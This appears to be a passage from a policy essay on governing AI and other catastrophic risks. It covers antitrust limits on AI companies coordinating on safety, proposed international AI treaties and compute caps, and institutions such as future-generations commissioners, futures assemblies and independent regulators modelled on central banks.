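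In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar appeal to safety from a society of engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept the claim that competition itself was harmful as a defence. The AI companies could still argue that several people who endorse an essay on the same day have not necessarily agreed to anything. A shared safety test is also easier to defend than a shared limit on progress.

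Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks.

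Lawyers disagree about whether companies need new legislation to collaborate on AI safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law can accommodate safety agreements between competitors or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. The government is already revising its general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

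It is reasonable to be suspicious of an agreement between AI companies to slow down, because it can both make AI safer and protect the companies that sign it. Companies that limit their output together can usually charge more. A government could permit a slowdown without permitting a cartel if it approved the terms, could end the agreement at any time, and forbade the companies to discuss prices or customers. The US Defense Production Act already protects some government-supervised agreements between competitors from antitrust claims when they serve national defence.

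### Proposals for an AI treaty

An American waiver would not bind Chinese companies, so some proposals are international. Altman and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need something like the IAEA. A headline in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) indicates that Singapore had proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety by late September 2026. Framework conventions usually start with general duties, and governments add specific ones later.

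The climate framework convention shows the weakness of this approach. Barrett points out that nearly every country joined and every member complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply and change what they do, and doing better on one of these often means doing worse on another. Harstad describes this as a choice between deep agreements with few members and shallow ones with many. A deep agreement may suit AI better for now, since one between the United States and China would cover nearly all the most advanced models.

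In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, published a draft of a very demanding international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners of more than 16 of the most advanced chips of 2025, or the equivalent, would have to register them and accept monitoring. The draft would also restrict research that could make AI more efficient, because such research reduces the computing needed to train a capable system.

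The most common objection is that countries would cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. Inspections make cheating harder, but detecting a violation does not necessarily stop it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, yet the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Enforcement against the United States or China would be harder still, because each can veto action by the United Nations Security Council. In practice, each would have to rely on its own ability to resume development or retaliate if the other cheated, so the treaty would have to expose cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

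An agency strong enough to prevent cheating could itself be dangerous. If it could shut down any large data centre, whoever controlled it could disable a rival's economy. Restrictions on research might require governments to monitor scientists, and some governments would use that power against their critics. The IAEA avoids much of this danger because it inspects facilities without owning them and cannot impose punishments itself. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority far more control. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would be safer, but a powerful state could defy it more easily.

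Even a treaty that worked perfectly would delay some of AI's benefits, including medical ones, and some people would die before those benefits arrived. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much safer the delay would make it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, but the pollsters did not ask what they would give up. Governments could preserve more of the benefits by letting people keep using existing models and restricting only certain work, such as automating AI research. Inspectors would find such a limit harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because companies can use the same chips to run an automated researcher or to answer customers' questions.

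## Institutions meant to lengthen political time horizons

A treaty works only if governments keep paying for inspections and enforcing limits long after the leaders who signed it have left office. Governments also neglect dangers they could address without a treaty, as California did when it stopped maintaining its mobile hospitals. Reformers have therefore proposed institutions to make governments plan further ahead. Some of these institutions would take decisions away from people who are about to face an election. Others would leave the decisions with them but make neglect of the future more visible and more politically damaging.

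Finland's emergency reserves show why it can help to fund a precaution outside the annual budget. A levy on energy pays for them, so they do not compete with schools and tax cuts each year. When other countries were struggling to get masks in March 2020, Finland opened its stockpile, although some of the masks were past their expiry date. Fear of Russia probably did at least as much as the levy to sustain the reserves.

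### Four proposals

The best-known proposals come from the philosophers John and MacAskill in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*. They think politicians neglect the future partly because they know too little about it, partly because they care too little, and partly because elections and short budget periods discourage even those who know and care from acting.

John and MacAskill's most modest proposal is for research institutes inside government that would choose their own subjects. Professional associations could select the researchers, and the legislature might have to read and answer the reports. The model for these institutes is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 study, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. John and MacAskill also cite an estimate that its work on synthetic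 fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress had subsidised these fuels because it expected oil to keep getting scarcer, so the office seems to have helped save money partly by questioning a long-term forecast.

Posterity impact statements would work like the environmental impact statements that many governments already require. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish an estimate of those effects. A bill that Lord Bird introduced in the British Parliament would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. Legislators whose proposals would harm future people might face only embarrassment, or they might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. However, a government could still neglect pandemics without publishing a statement, because only proposed laws would require one.

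A futures assembly would consist of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who advise the government for about two years on behalf of future generations. They would earn roughly what legislators earn and have no campaigns to fund. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. This shows that randomly chosen citizens can help resolve an issue politicians find awkward, but not that they will make sacrifices for people not yet born. Experiments described by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* are more relevant, because participants who deliberated as an imagined future generation were more likely to support long-term policies.

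John and MacAskill's most radical proposal is an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Laws would have to pass both houses, so neither present nor future generations could dominate. Members of the upper house would be chosen at random, with some seats reserved for experts, and would have to justify their decisions by reference to measurable long-term goals.

### Pensions that depend on the future

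Decades later, a body of that time would judge how well members of the upper house had served the future, and its judgment would determine the size of their pensions. John's later paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, explains how such rewards could form a chain in a futures assembly.

1. The assembly of 2030 makes its decisions.
2. The assembly of 2060 sets the 2030 members' bonuses, based on the effects of those decisions and on how fairly they judged their own predecessors.
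3. The assembly of 2090 does the same for the members of 2060.

Members serving in 2060 will want to please those serving in 2090, so members serving in 2030 have a reason to consider what people in 2090 will want. In principle, this chain can extend as far as anyone can usefully predict.

These incentives can also fail if everyone knows which assembly will be the last, because nobody will reward its members for judging fairly. If the assembly before it expects an unfair judgment, it has no reason to behave well either, and the same applies to each earlier assembly. John thinks a sense of justice might be enough to keep the last assembly honest, as it is for most juries. A chain with no known end avoids this problem, but each assembly could still give its predecessors a full bonus whatever they had done. John expects legislators to abolish an assembly that did this, which gives its members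 a reason not to.

In the model, fair judging is worthwhile for a member when

γ < 1 − δ,

where γ is roughly how much members value their predecessors' money compared with their own, and δ is the chance that they will never receive a bonus themselves. Suppose that the assembly has a 5% chance of abolition each year. It then has only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years, so δ is at least 79%. Members who care a tenth as much about their predecessors' money as about their own would still judge fairly. But a promised bonus of $100,000 would be worth at most $21,000 to them, which may not outweigh a lobbyist's offer of a job next year.

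### Bodies that governments have tried

By 2021, more than half of the world's constitutions mentioned future generations, compared with fewer than ten before the late 1960s. Few countries have created an institution to represent future generations. Averchenkova and colleagues note that most of these institutions rely on advocacy and reports and have little legal power.

| Body | Main power | Position in 2026 |
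|---|---|---|
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Could delay a bill while preparing an opinion | Abolished |
| Hungary: ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Could investigate complaints and challenge harmful decisions | Deputy in a larger office |
| Finland: Committee for the Future, 1993 | Replies to the government's report on the future | Permanent committee of parliament |
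| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Reviews public bodies, which must respond to recommendations | Second commissioner in office |
| United Kingdom: Climate Change Committee, 2008 | Recommends legal limits on emissions | Operating, but the Conservatives have promised to repeal its founding Act |

Israel's commissioner had unusual access to lawmaking. The 2001 law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), required parliament to send him every bill and committees to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, compare this to a temporary veto, which was most useful when a budget deadline was close. The only commissioner, former judge Shlomo Shoham, seldom used it. He thought delays would antagonise all sides, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's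 *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), and parliament could amend the law by a simple majority.

With at most four staff, Shoham launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded, though some might have succeeded without him. For example, he campaigned to preserve the coast, and Israel passed a coastal protection law in 2004, but environmental groups had wanted one too. His mandate also excluded foreign and security policy, which would have prevented him from working on nuclear weapons. Parliament left the post empty when his term ended in 2006 and abolished it in 2010. Members objected to the cost and interference, and one complained that the commission was "depriving us of our role". Five members of the Knesset proposed a new commission in 2021, but that parliament dissolved the next year without creating one.

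*The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes the powers of Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, the lawyer Sándor Fülöp, as strong and very specific. He opposed a straw-burning power plant near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site, and it was never built. But according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the government merged the country's specialist ombudsmen into one office in 2012 and made Fülöp a deputy, and he resigned. His successors have kept some influence. In 2018 one of them criticised a law that would have let landowners drill wells without a permit. The president referred the law to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down.

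Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament who study long-term questions and respond to each government's report on the future. It rarely handles bills, so it is hard to name a law it changed. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio concluded in a 2020 paper that it had little influence on ordinary lawmaking. Its limited influence may be one reason it has lasted more than 30 years.

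The Welsh commissioner, a post created by the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, can claim a more visible success. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. But the First Minister said he would have cancelled it because of the cost alone. The Act is also difficult to enforce. When parents tried to use it to stop a school closure, a judge found its duties too general to support their case.

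The Climate Change Committee has a narrower task and more influence. It recommends five-year limits on British emissions about 12 years in advance. The government must set each limit in law and explain why if it rejects the recommendation. Governments of different parties set the first six limits at the recommended levels, and in 2019 Parliament adopted the committee's target of net-zero emissions by 2050. The committee has been less successful at getting governments to do what the limits require. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars by five years despite its advice. Courts have helped by ruling in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans did not meet its legal duties.

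British emissions in 2024 were about half their 1990 level. Much of the fall came from replacing coal with gas and wind power, which would have happened to some extent without the committee.

### Why central banks are the model

Independent central banks are the most successful example of moving decisions away from elections. The case for them rests on a problem called time inconsistency, in which a government's best plan today will no longer look best to it when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977. In a simple version, a government's payoff is

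b(π − πᵉ) − aπ²/2,

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. Inflation above expectations creates jobs for a while, which are worth b for each percentage point, and a measures the harm from inflation itself. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing inflation of b/a.

Suppose b is 4 and a is 1. If the government promises zero inflation and keeps that promise, its payoff is 0. If people believe the promise, the government can raise its payoff to 8 by creating 4% inflation. But people know this, so they expect 4%, and the government ends up with 4% inflation, no extra jobs and a payoff of −8. It would do better to hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. If the banker's a is 2, inflation falls to 2%.

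Promises to restrain a technology can fail in the same way. A government may sincerely intend to refuse a licence to any AI model that fails a safety test, but refusal looks much less attractive once a company has spent billions on a model and hired thousands of people. The company can foresee this and may take the test less seriously. An independent regulator could serve as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise harder to break later.

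The evidence on inflation is encouraging, though not conclusive. In a 1993 study of 16 rich countries, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, without slower economic growth. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, compared with more than 7% in Italy and New Zealand. But Germans also remembered hyperinflation, and the economist Adam Posen argued that opposition to inflation from banks and other groups explains both the low inflation and the independence. Legal independence is also not enough on its own. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

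If Posen is right, catastrophic technologies are a harder case than inflation, because the opponents of inflation are rich and organised, while the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe mostly are not.

Inflation is also unusually easy to measure. Statisticians publish the rate every month, and the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter if it misses the 2% target by more than a percentage point. Nobody can check a regulator of rare disasters this way, because even a careless one will probably go many years without a catastrophe.

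The Climate Change Committee resembles a central bank more than the other bodies do, partly because carbon emissions can be measured. As a partial substitute for a record of disasters, American nuclear regulators estimate the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They aim to keep that chance below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators cannot estimate the risks of AI in the same way because it has no comparable set of parts.

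### Reviewing what agencies fail to do

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, checks whether the benefits of major new rules justify their costs. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that it can do this only after an agency has proposed a rule. If an agency ignores a dangerous technology, OIRA has no rule to review. Similarly, courts often strike down rules but very rarely order an agency to write one.

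This matters more when agencies are reluctant to regulate. Livermore thinks they often are, because a new rule brings years of paperwork, litigation and criticism, though some economists assume agencies are always eager to regulate. Catastrophic risks are especially easy to neglect because responsibility for them is unclear. Many agencies shared responsibility for pandemics before COVID-19, and he could not identify a lead agency for advanced AI or bioengineering.

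He proposes that the president order a government-wide review, led by OIRA, to look for precautions that are worth their cost. The public would comment, and the results could include new rules, research funding or requests to Congress. After clearing the backlog of neglected risks, the review would become routine. Shulman and Thornley's calculations for pandemics and AI suggest it would find some good candidates.

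Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters", one of which urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their old rules and identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. These precedents show that OIRA can influence what agencies work on, but Livermore admits that this work may have displaced something more valuable.

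The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on the president. OIRA serves whoever holds the office, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. A review required by law would be harder to drop. Congress took a step in this direction in 2022 by ordering an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024, but it did not oblige any agency to act on its findings.

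### Old incentives in new bodies

Public-choice theory, which analyses officials as people with their own interests, suggests a more general objection. In July 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel asked why John and MacAskill's new bodies would escape the pressures that distort existing ones. Companies would try to influence the research institutes. Members of a futures assembly would be instructed to serve future people, but nobody would check whether they did. Opponents of a project could use posterity impact statements to delay it for reasons unrelated to posterity.

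John replied that choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations, and replacing them often, would make capture harder. He also argued that most people already care somewhat about the future, so an assembly needs only to remove what stops them from acting on it. An assembly could plausibly remove the pressures of elections and campaign money, but it is less likely to remove lobbying, since a company could still offer members jobs after their two-year terms. The pension scheme better answers Riedel's point about incentives, if the assembly lasts long enough to pay the pensions.

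John found the objection that partisans could abuse impact statements the hardest to answer. American environmental impact statements took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and opponents have used them to delay wind farms and railways as well as oil pipelines. A false claim about the year 2100 will not come to light within a few years, as one about a river may. John suggested that an independent body could write the statements, which would reduce the abuse but give that body a good deal of power.

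Such power raises the question of who is entitled to speak for people who do not yet exist. Shoham thought he should preserve as many choices for them as possible, without deciding what they would want. This principle works fairly well for drinking water, but both sides of the argument over AI can use it, because extinction would end all choices and a long pause in AI development might deprive people of medicines. *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) argues that offices for future generations should be able to propose laws but not to delay or prevent them, which leaves the decision with elected politicians. Central banks reconcile independence with democracy differently. Politicians set the goal, and the bank chooses how to meet it.

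John and MacAskill conclude from the cases of Israel and Hungary that powerful bodies are currently too partisan to survive, so reformers should start with weak ones. The evidence is thin. The Office of Technology Assessment had no formal power, yet Congress stopped funding it in 1995, soon after Republicans won control. Hungary's government merged all its specialist ombudsmen, whether or not they had clashed with it. The UK's Climate Change Committee has more influence than most such bodies and has lasted 18 years. Broad support at the start may matter more than weakness, since only a handful of British legislators voted against the 2008 Climate Change Act, which created the committee.

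Public concern about the future comes and goes, but a law passed while people are paying attention can keep working after they lose interest, as the British limits on emissions have. This counters another argument from sceptics, that a society that cares about the future does not need special institutions and one that does not care will never create them.

### Can they keep up with AI?

Most of these institutions work slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment often took more than a year to finish a study. John proposes that members of a futures assembly spend about a year learning before they set policy, half of the two-year term he and MacAskill suggested. AI companies compete over leads of a few months, so an assembly that began work when a company announced a new model might finish after several more models had come out.

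These institutions are meant for dangers that arrive long after the politicians responsible have left office, but fast progress in AI could bring the danger sooner. If AI could cause a catastrophe within one presidential term, the president has a personal reason to prevent it, and ignorance, lobbying and fear of China become bigger obstacles than the next election. Deciding a politician's pension 30 years later would then add little incentive, although deciding it after five years might be useful.

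Institutions can act quickly if they already have the authority and the staff. In March 2020 the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates twice without waiting for a scheduled meeting. Britain's AI Security Institute, created in 2023, has the staff to test new models before their release but lacks the power to block them.

A slow regulator is less dangerous if companies need its permission to release a model. When a company may release a model unless someone objects in time, delays favour the company. Under a licensing law, a delay keeps the model off the market, so the company has a reason to supply information quickly and to lobby for more inspectors. However, it also has a reason to lobby against the law. A regulator that gets no credit for useful products may also be too cautious, as critics say happened with nuclear power.
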